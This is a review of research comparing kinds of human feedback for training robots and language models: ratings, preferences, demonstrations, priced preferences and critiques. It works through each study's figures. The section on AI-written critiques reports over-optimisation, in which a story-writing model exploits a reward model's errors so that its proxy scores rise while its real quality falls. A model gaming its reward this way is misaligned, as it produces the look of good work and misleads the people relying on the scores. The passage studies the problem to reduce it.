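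Metz and colleagues found that moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections. They suggest that noise stops the network from relying too heavily on small differences between clips. For corrections and comparisons, the mistakes may also have revealed the size of reward gaps, as Bradley–Terry errors do. The researchers also saw an improvement with noisy descriptions, but adding random noise to a score is a garbling, so any benefit there must come from how the network trains.

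## Studies of people giving feedback

Researchers have to collect feedback from people to measure how often they make mistakes and how long they take to answer. Most of these studies are small, and their results depend heavily on the task and on how the researchers asked for feedback.

### Stars or choices for a robot

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2022), Hindemith and colleagues asked 30 people to teach a humanoid robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the other watched two attempts and picked the better one. A session ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

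The two groups' robots used different learning algorithms, so the researchers then replaced the people with cameras that measured how far the ball landed from the cup. One algorithm received the distances, and the other received only a label showing which of two attempts came closer. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

| Judge | Feedback | Average attempts until first hit | Share of attempts that hit |
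|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stars | 36 | 18% |
| People | Choices | 19 | 30% |
| Camera | Distances | 24 | 25% |
| Camera | Choices | 28 | 19% |

When people gave the feedback, choices worked significantly better than ratings on both measures. People had given an average of 36 ratings by the first hit, compared with fewer than ten choices. When the feedback came from the camera, distances led to significantly more hits, but the difference in first hits was not significant.

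The camera's choices are derived from its distances and add no information, so a learner that uses the distances well can't do worse with them than with the choices. People make their choices as separate judgments, and here those choices were evidently better than their star ratings. Many raters said they gave high ratings to near misses at first, but later only to hits. The paper puts the number of these raters at ten in the text but six in a table.

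The two groups found the work about equally demanding, and their sessions took a similar time (432 seconds with choices and 389 with stars).

### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) tested DemPref, a method in which people first give demonstrations and then comparisons. Fifteen people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons.

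The researchers had chosen these amounts so that, with a simulated teacher, four extra demonstrations would be about as useful as 15 comparisons. With human teachers, the comparisons were more useful. Participants judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task and preferred to use that method in future. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so their demonstrations were poor. In one test layout, some robots trained only on demonstrations avoided the block so strongly that they never reached for the goal.

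But participants didn't find DemPref easier. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. Counting only the answers would leave out this wait. The study also had no group that gave only comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the single demonstration helped. In simulations, one demonstration saved 10 to 25 comparisons, depending on the task.

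Bıyık and colleagues also argue that a learner should collect demonstrations before comparisons. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing it. Their proof is incomplete for a series of questions, because it assumes that picking the best question each time also produces the best series. In simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

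People may not choose this order themselves. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people with a limited budget taught a simulated arm and tended to evaluate its attempts before giving demonstrations.

The quality of people's answers also depends on the questions. In another study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot. Each person got 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by "volume removal", which selects questions whose answers would rule out as many reward functions as possible. Volume removal can favour a pair of identical options because it doesn't account for how hard the question is to answer. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the simulated tasks, they were also less likely to say they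 couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

### Information per minute

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people spent 30 minutes labelling short clips of a simulated robot "good" or "bad", and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips. On average, they gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 preferences per minute, so each preference took about 60% longer than a rating.

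Comparing was faster than rating in crowdsourcing tests by Shah and colleagues, but it also involved fewer answers. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, comparing two clips takes 6.9 seconds and rating both takes 8.6, so comparing is also faster per pair.

These speeds raise the earlier break-even point between ratings and comparisons. For many results of nearly equal reward, with β = 1, ratings are more informative per answer if their noise variance is below 2. A person can give 1.6 ratings in the time it takes to make one comparison, so ratings are more informative per minute if their noise variance is below about 3.2.

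A good/bad label is a very coarse rating. If people separate good clips from bad ones as sharply as they compare two clips, a label provides at most as much information as a rating with a noise variance of 4. Preferences are then about twice as informative as labels per answer, but only about 24% more informative per minute. In a task where the robot had to run fast, the clips were often very similar and each preference took more than twice as long as a rating. In that task, labels provide slightly more information per minute than preferences.

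In the two tasks with a known reward, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. People found rating less demanding but liked the two methods equally. Only seven people did each of these tasks, so one person who misunderstood the goal could noticeably change the average.

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared how much effort four kinds of feedback take. Half of the 144 participants worked on a spacecraft-landing game and half on image captions. Each person gave demonstrations, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, preferences, and a simple form of critique in which they marked the best part of an attempt or the part of an image that justified a caption. While answering, they pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, because slower reactions suggest a heavier mental load.

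Critiques were the most demanding and least usable in both tasks, while demonstrations and thumbs ratings were the least demanding. Demonstrating was probably easier here than with the robot arm because participants only had to press one of four keys or type a caption. The study measured effort and confidence, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback would have taught a learner the most.

### When ratings and preferences disagree

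Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and preferences for the same 500 pairs of answers from a language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item, then compared the preferences implied by the ratings with the stated ones:

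| | Stated preference for A | Stated tie | Stated preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rated higher | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Equal ratings | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| B rated higher | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, usually because only one of them produced a tie. They favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. Two unrelated sets of judgments with the same totals would disagree on about 67% of pairs.

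Much of this disagreement may come from differences between people rather than between methods. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's stated preference with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side was a tie. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%. But the table compares two groups of three, which should agree more often than one person and a group of three, so the method of asking probably has some effect too.

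These figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate comparisons are. Suppose each pair has a right answer, everyone is equally accurate, people make mistakes independently, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side. Agreement of 62.7% then implies that one person's comparison is right about 71% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 80% of the time. The ratings agree with that majority 63.1% of the time, which implies that the preferences derived from them are right about 72% of the time.

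On these assumptions, one comparison is about as accurate as six ratings, three for each answer. Comparisons would therefore be better per minute even if each took 1.6 times as long as a rating. The estimate for ratings has a margin of error of at least five percentage points, and the researchers rounded the average ratings, which turned some small differences into ties.

The calculation also assumes that both methods measure the same thing, which may not be true. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull. People rating the answers separately marked down the dense one for not following the instructions. Averaging more judgments wouldn't remove a difference like this.

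How people judged answers also affected which kind of feedback seemed to train a better model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on AI-generated ratings and another on AI-generated preferences, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, training on preferences raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for preferences and 5 for ratings.

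### How noisy ratings are

In the same study, one person's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, each rating has a noise variance of about 1.3 squared points. That figure includes both each person's inconsistency and differences between people.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides evidence on inconsistency alone. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, and never by more than one point. This implies a noise variance of 0.10 to 0.17, or 0.24 to 0.37 when rescaled to a seven-point scale. Annotators agreed much less with each other than with their own earlier ratings, with correlations between annotators of 0.45 for similarity of meaning and 0.69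 for similarity of form.

If quality ratings follow the same pattern, most of their noise comes from differences between people. Having the same person rate both results would then help a learner more than asking each person to be more careful. But judging similarity is a different task from judging quality, and annotators may have remembered their first ratings.

### People who do not notice a swapped choice

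*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people recognise their own preferences. Fifty crowdworkers were each given 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better answer in each pair. After half of these choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one of the two answers. This was the answer they had picked, except on four pages, which showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it.

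The 50 participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them didn't notice any. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

In 69 cases, the reason people gave matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. In 42 cases, they praised features of the answer they had rejected. Another 71 reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either answer. Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, and Wu reports that humans checked the initial sorting.

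The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were random. People may have had stable preferences but a poor memory of the text, and Wu didn't check this by asking them to choose again. Some may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. Swaps would also be easier to notice on platforms that keep both answers on the screen.

Still, the result makes it harder to treat an answer as a reading of a fixed reward in the person's mind. Wu argues that people construct preferences while answering, so the wording and layout of a question can influence the answer. The likelihood of an answer would then depend on both the reward and how the learner asks. If a layout pushes everyone towards the same answer, collecting more answers with that layout won't correct the bias.

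### What a written reason would have to add

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If they and the earlier annotators were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each group was right about 67% of the time. Earlier work on the same dataset found that researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time. Wu infers from that figure that 10–15% of the labels are wrong, but under the same assumptions the error rate would be about 25%.

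Starting from even odds, a 67%-accurate comparison provides 0.09 bits, about a third as much as the 80% comparison in the running example. The 67% comparison also ranks below the error-free critic who is silent half the time.

Real critics can also be vague, and a vague remark is little better than silence. In Wu's swapped trials, 35.5% of reasons were vague. Suppose a critic is vague that often when asked about two letters, and the learner treats vague remarks as silence. The critic's specific remarks would have to reach the following accuracy for the critique to rank above each alternative:

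| Alternative to one critique | Accuracy needed for specific remarks |
|---|---|
| One 80% comparison | 97% |
| One 67% comparison | 77% |
| Three independent 67% comparisons | 90% |

*RLHF Deciphered* estimates that written comments take about three times as long as preferences. Accounting for that time, as the last row does, raises the required accuracy from 77% to 90%. We can't tell from Wu's study whether people reach either figure, because it didn't measure how accurate their reasons were on ordinary trials. People may also have been unusually vague on the swapped trials, because they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

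### Judging accuracy without a known reward

Cup-and-ball has an obvious measure of success, but most tasks don't. The error rates above are based on agreement between people, so differences in taste count as mistakes. Robotics researchers often treat the reward programmed into a simulation as the right answer instead, but people may want something else.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. Each clip's programmed reward was displayed above it to help with close calls. In comparisons like the paper's example, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward, because high-scoring movements can still look clumsy. The eight people in the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to attempts with similar programmed rewards. They may have been inconsistent, or cared about something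 the programmed reward left out.

Poor results with people can also have a technical cause. In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), 11 people taught a program that chose whether to ask for demonstrations, corrections, preferences or good/bad ratings. It learned noticeably less well from them than from simulated teachers. But for the landing game, the program had to choose from 2,200 stored trajectories, because generating new ones would have taken minutes per question. When Callaghan applied the same limit to the simulated teachers, the program's performance fell by a similar amount.

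## Experiments in imitation learning and language-model training

In early work on RLHF, on summaries in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the output of language models trained on comparisons to that of models trained only on demonstrations. This doesn't show that a comparison carries more information than a demonstration, because the data, the training method and the starting point also differed.

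The models that learned from comparisons had already learned from demonstrations, so the studies measured what comparisons add to demonstrations. Even a lower-ranked kind of feedback can add something. People also spent extra hours on the comparisons, which they could have spent on more demonstrations. The developers used imitation for the demonstrations but reinforcement learning for the comparisons.

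The training method alone can make a large difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems in several ways and averaged its scores on eight tests:

| Feedback | Training method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.0 |
| Expert solutions | Imitation | 33.0 |
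| Right/wrong grades | Imitation of the model's own correct solutions | 34.3 |
| Right/wrong grades | Reinforcement learning | 41.2 |

Reinforcement learning from grades scored 8.1 points higher than imitation of experts, but 6.9 of those points came from using the grades in reinforcement learning instead of imitation. With a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which kind of feedback scored higher depended on the training method. Expert solutions led to a score of 56.3, while grades led to 54.8 with imitation and 63.8 with reinforcement learning.

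### Putting a price on a preference

Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt don't show how much each prompt matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of MIT, proves that this can make it impossible to choose the right model.

Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first gives a better answer about the dose of a medicine, and the second writes a better letter to a landlord. One user cares more about the medicine and prefers the first model, while another cares more about the letter and prefers the second. Both users prefer the same answer to each prompt, so their comparisons of individual answers are identical. An algorithm given only those comparisons must choose the same model for both users, and it will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the two users agree on all of them.

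Counting wins can therefore favour the less useful model. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts.

The proof assumes that people's choices are noiseless and that they only compare answers to the same prompt. If the learner could ask whether a user would rather have the better medical answer or the better letter, a single ordinal answer would settle the choice. Noisy comparisons could also reveal the sizes of the gaps if people followed the Bradley–Terry model with the same β on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies don't track importance, since nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. The frequencies could even rank the gaps in the wrong order. If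 people notice the spelling mistake 98% of the time but the wrong dose only 70% of the time, a Bradley–Terry fit makes the spelling gap 4.6 times as large as the medical one.

The result also matters only when training has to make one answer worse to improve another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough if the learner can generate several answers to each prompt and keep the best one. But the same model weights produce both the medical answer and the letter, so improving the medical answer can make the letter worse, and then the right order isn't enough.

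Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons, and by the end of training the model fitted 27 of them worse than at the start. Mistaken labels may explain some of these cases, because a model that learns what people usually prefer will fit a wrong label less well.

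To measure how important each preference was, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers to compare pairs of chatbot answers, pick the better one and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The payments were hypothetical. For some pairs, the labellers gave a value relative to a reference improvement instead of a sum of money. They provided more than 25,000 judgments and said that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers then divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, so that labellers who tended to state higher prices would not count for more.

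A priced preference ranks as more informative than the plain preference it contains, but the price may be too noisy to help. In a small check, labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 79% of the time.

Two of the paper's checks on the prices are weaker than they look. The prices have thinner tails than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model's logistic curve describes how choices vary on the same pair and doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary between pairs. In the second check, a model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained with DPO. But only the first model was trained to predict prices, and it could have reduced its error just by predicting values close to zero.

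The fine-tuning experiments are a better test. They use a variant of DPO that minimises

(r̂(y′) − r̂(y) − w)²

where w is the price of moving from answer y to answer y′. The implied reward r̂ of an answer is higher the more training has raised its probability compared with the original model.

In the first experiment, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They gave comparisons and prices for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, counting ties as right for both. The prices therefore contained useful information about priorities. However, the researchers had piloted several versions and expanded the one with promising results, which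 may exaggerate the advantage.

The second experiment used simulated feedback. One version of a 7-billion-parameter model learned from the exact reward gap between the answers in each pair, and another learned only from which answer had the higher reward. The first version ended with a 50% higher average reward, and after 2,000 training steps it had already passed the level the second reached after 14,000. This is the best case for prices, since no human labeller can report an exact gap.

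The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the human prices. The table shows how often, in held-out pairs, the trained model favoured the answer people preferred. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point.

| Strength of penalty | DPO | Trained on prices | DPO, pairs weighted by price | Trained on prices, pairs weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
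| 0.1 (main result) | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

In the main result, prices barely changed how many answers the model got right, but they helped it get the more important ones right. The model did better on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% compared with 44.8%) and worse on those that differed in style (55.6% compared with 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, its answers beat GPT-4's 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for DPO.

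The advantage of prices ranged from zero to 15 points depending on the penalty, so the choice of penalty mattered at least as much as the kind of feedback. Still, this is one of the most closely matched comparisons of ordinal and cardinal human feedback, with the same people, prompts and base model, and similar time per answer.

### Reducing critiques to scores

Researchers can test whether the wording of a critique helps by reducing the critique to a number and training again. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, using eight simulated control tasks, such as parking a car and putting a lid on a box. The learner had a few expert demonstrations and many of mixed quality.

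A program wrote the critiques from templates. At each step, it described how far the task had progressed, whether the action was good and how to correct the movement. A small language model learned to predict these critiques from the situation and the action. The researchers then trained the policy to take actions that would get the same critiques as the expert's actions.

They also trained versions in which categories or a single score replaced the sentences. The demonstrations and the policy's network stayed the same. These are the average success rates over the eight tasks, for a simple network and for a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one:

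| Policy | Demonstrations only | Plus scores | Plus categories | Plus sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 71.8% | 73.3% | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| Diffusion policy | 79.1% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 82.6% |

Sentences worked better than scores, but the comparison with categories makes this result harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues say the categories encode the same information as the sentences. If so, the advantage of sentences over categories must come from how the learner uses them, or from chance. For the simple network, more than half of the gap between sentences and categories comes from one task, hammering a nail.

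Human critiques might help less than the program's, because people vary their wording and make mistakes. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the program's remarks in a wordier, more human style, the simple network's success rate on the lid task fell from 80% to 68%. With remarks written by o4-mini, a general-purpose AI model, the success rate was 55%, about the same as with randomly shuffled remarks. The movement corrections o4-mini suggested matched the program's only 19% of the time.

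### Critiques written by people

Two studies used human critiques from HelpSteer3, a dataset of chatbot answers, to train generative reward models. These are language models that critique two answers and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward them only for choosing correctly, but a model that guesses will be right about half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the models' critiques with human ones and found that, even with strong commercial models, 26% to 34% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

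They therefore gave the model a bonus when it chose correctly and its critique made the same main points as the human one. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether the critiques matched. For pairs without a human critique, they trained a separate model to predict the bonus.

To measure the bonus's effect, the researchers trained a reward model without it, using the same data and training settings. On seven tests of choosing the better answer, average accuracy was 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The difference between the reward models was larger when the researchers used them to train chatbots. AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-based reward model in 52% of cases and the other chatbot in 39%, with ties in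 the rest.

A bonus reduces the whole critique to a number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to keep more of the detail. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each critique into a list of key points. Another model learned to write such lists for any pair, and a third checked the reward model's critique against the list. The critique's score was

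2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of key points it made correctly, u the number it missed and e the number it got wrong. A critique with three correct points, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. When all the model's attempts chose the wrong answer, it also got to see which points it had missed and try again.

Li and colleagues compared the methods using the same preference data and the same two base models. The figures are average accuracies on seven tests:

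| Feedback used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Preferences and critiques, reduced to a bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Preferences and critiques, as key points | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The bonus made almost no difference here, while the key points raised accuracy by about three points. Some of that gain may come from Qwen3.7-Max, which interpreted the critiques, and from the extra attempts. But accuracy also rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, so the critiques themselves probably helped.

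In both studies, human critiques also helped little unless the learner could apply what it learned from them to other pairs. When Li and colleagues used key points only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average was 67.4%, the same as with preferences alone. In the study by Wang and colleagues, giving the bonus only for pairs with human critiques lowered accuracy compared with never giving it. They attribute the drop to inconsistent rewards across the two sets of data.

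Neither study accounts for the time people need to write critiques. If a critique takes three times as long as a preference, the 12,000 critiques and 48,000 plain preferences took as long to collect as 84,000 preferences. A fair test would then have given the preference-only model 84,000 pairs instead of 60,000.

### Critiques written by AI

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used AI models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The expert model gave each piece of work detailed written feedback and a score. Ye and Benton trained a weaker reward model to imitate this grading, then trained the model producing the stories or plans to get higher scores from the reward model. At intervals, the expert model graded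 a new batch of work and they updated the reward model.

The main danger was over-optimisation, in which the writer exploits the reward model's mistakes, so that the reward model's scores keep rising while the expert's scores start to fall. In the story task, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of every update. A reward model trained on the same amount of grading, but also on the written feedback, remained useful for much longer, and the writer improved as much as it would have if the expert had graded every story.

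The written feedback contained most of the useful information. In a smaller test, reward models trained on it alone did as well as those that also received the scores. Both recovered about 80% of the possible improvement.

However, the score-only model produced a number directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first, so some of the benefit may come from reasoning before scoring. Testing a reward model that reasons but learns only from scores would separate the two explanations. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

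With Haiku, learning from written feedback needed a tenth as many graded plans as training directly on the expert's scores. However, a detailed review takes a human expert much longer than a score, so comparing methods by the number of graded samples favours written feedback. If a review takes ten times as long as a score, written feedback saves the expert no time.

Zhang and colleagues used critiques to help a model correct its solutions. Their method, Critique-GRPO, applies when all the model's attempts at a problem are wrong. The model reads a critique of each attempt and tries again. Training then includes some of the new solutions, preferably correct ones. Other AI models, usually GPT-4o, wrote the detailed critiques.

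After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 29% of the problems in its training set. When it was told only that its solution was wrong, it corrected 7% of these problems, and adding the right answer didn't help. When it was given a step-by-step critique, it corrected 55%. Such a critique can include much of the correct working, so the model may have received something close to a demonstration.

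In the full training runs, the benefit of detailed critiques was smaller:

| Feedback | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong grades, best method without critiques | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Plus a remark that the solution is wrong | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Plus a remark that also gives the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Plus a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Training with the simplest remark, which repeats what the grade already shows, achieved more than 40% of the total gain for both models, so that part of the gain must come from the second attempt and other changes in training. Similarly, Qwen3-8B scored 68.1 when it critiqued its own solutions, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques.

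Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. Training on critique-guided solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 0.6 points, and choosing better solutions to train on raised it by another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to unlikely steps in the new solutions. This weighting applies only to solutions that the critiques helped to produce, so it is hard to separate the effect of the critiques from that of the training method.

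In theory, critics that identify the first mistake can make the search exponentially easier, as the analysis using the transfer eluder dimension showed. These gains of a few points are much smaller, partly because the model already knows a lot about solving the problems and doesn't have to try every possible combination of steps.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner can also get more information from comparisons by choosing better pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter language model. The baseline, offline RLHF, collects all its comparisons between answers from the original model, fits a reward model to them, and then uses that reward model to train the language model.

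The new method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it generates 16 answers. It uses 100 versions of the last part of the reward model, each with slightly different predictions, and selects for comparison the pair of answers for which the predicted chance of choosing the first answer varies most across these versions.

In one example, the prompt was to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The least useful pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral". Like information gain, the rule avoids pairs that are merely hard to predict.

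With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new method did as well as offline RLHF with 200,000, even though every answer was still a plain comparison between two responses. But the method also used newer answers and added a small bonus to every training signal, which prevented performance from collapsing. Online training without chosen pairs was already much better than offline RLHF, so choosing better pairs can't account for all of the more than tenfold reduction.

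No people gave feedback during this experiment either. A reward model trained on human feedback and based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The same simulator also evaluated the results. The test therefore shows how quickly the method learned to produce results that this simulator rates highly, when the simulated choices have exactly the form that the method assumes.

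Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold saving, with one million comparisons matching one billion in offline RLHF. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, so the prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons.

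Small errors in the curves can greatly change a prediction this far from the data. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 comparisons, a 1,000-fold saving at one million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If b were 1.8 times as large, the saving would be about 230-fold.

Even the measured saving suggests that differences within one kind of feedback can be larger than those between kinds. The Fisher information calculations also suggest this. When people choose almost at random, a demonstration is more informative than a random pair of letters but less informative than a well-chosen pair. The results of a study that tests demonstrations against badly chosen comparisons may therefore depend more on the choice of questions than on the kind of feedback.

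Choosing questions doesn't always help, though. Ye and Benton tried picking the samples on which the reward model's grades varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither worked better than picking at random. They used only five to ten samples at a time to write grading instructions, so there was less to gain from choosing well. One model's repeated grades also vary partly at random, and that variation doesn't show that the expert's answer would be informative.

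### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would allot the same amount of human time to each kind of feedback, including time spent reading and waiting. In the time people need for 1,000 plain comparisons, they could give about 910 to 940 priced comparisons, or about 330 critiques if each critique takes three times as long as a plain comparison. The researchers should measure these times during the study, since they depend heavily on the task, and should randomly assign people to each kind of feedback.

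All groups should work on the same prompts. The learner should choose its questions at random for every group, or by the best available method for each kind of feedback. If one group compares the model's latest answers while another demonstrates tasks from an old list, any difference between their results could come from the age of the data or the kind of feedback.

The base model also has to be the same, but that alone doesn't make the test neutral. If the model has already learned from thousands of demonstrations, more of them may repeat what it knows, while the first comparisons can still correct its mistakes. Researchers could run the test twice, starting once from a model already trained on demonstrations and once from a model that wasn't.

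The training method is the hardest part to hold fixed, because imitation can use a demonstration directly but needs another step to use a preference. One option is to turn every kind of feedback into a reward model and then use the same reinforcement learning algorithm. This can put demonstrations at a disadvantage if the reward model uses only part of what they show, as in the experiments by Metz and colleagues. Another option is to train on each kind of feedback with both imitation and reinforcement learning, to show the effect of the method. Each version needs the same tuning effort, given how much a single penalty setting changed the results for prices.

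The final judges should be people who gave none of the training feedback. They should judge the answers in more than one way, because the method of judging affected Bansal and colleagues' results.

The test can include only prompts for which people can give every kind of feedback, so it leaves out answers that people can judge but couldn't write. Researchers should therefore also report how often people could give each kind of feedback.
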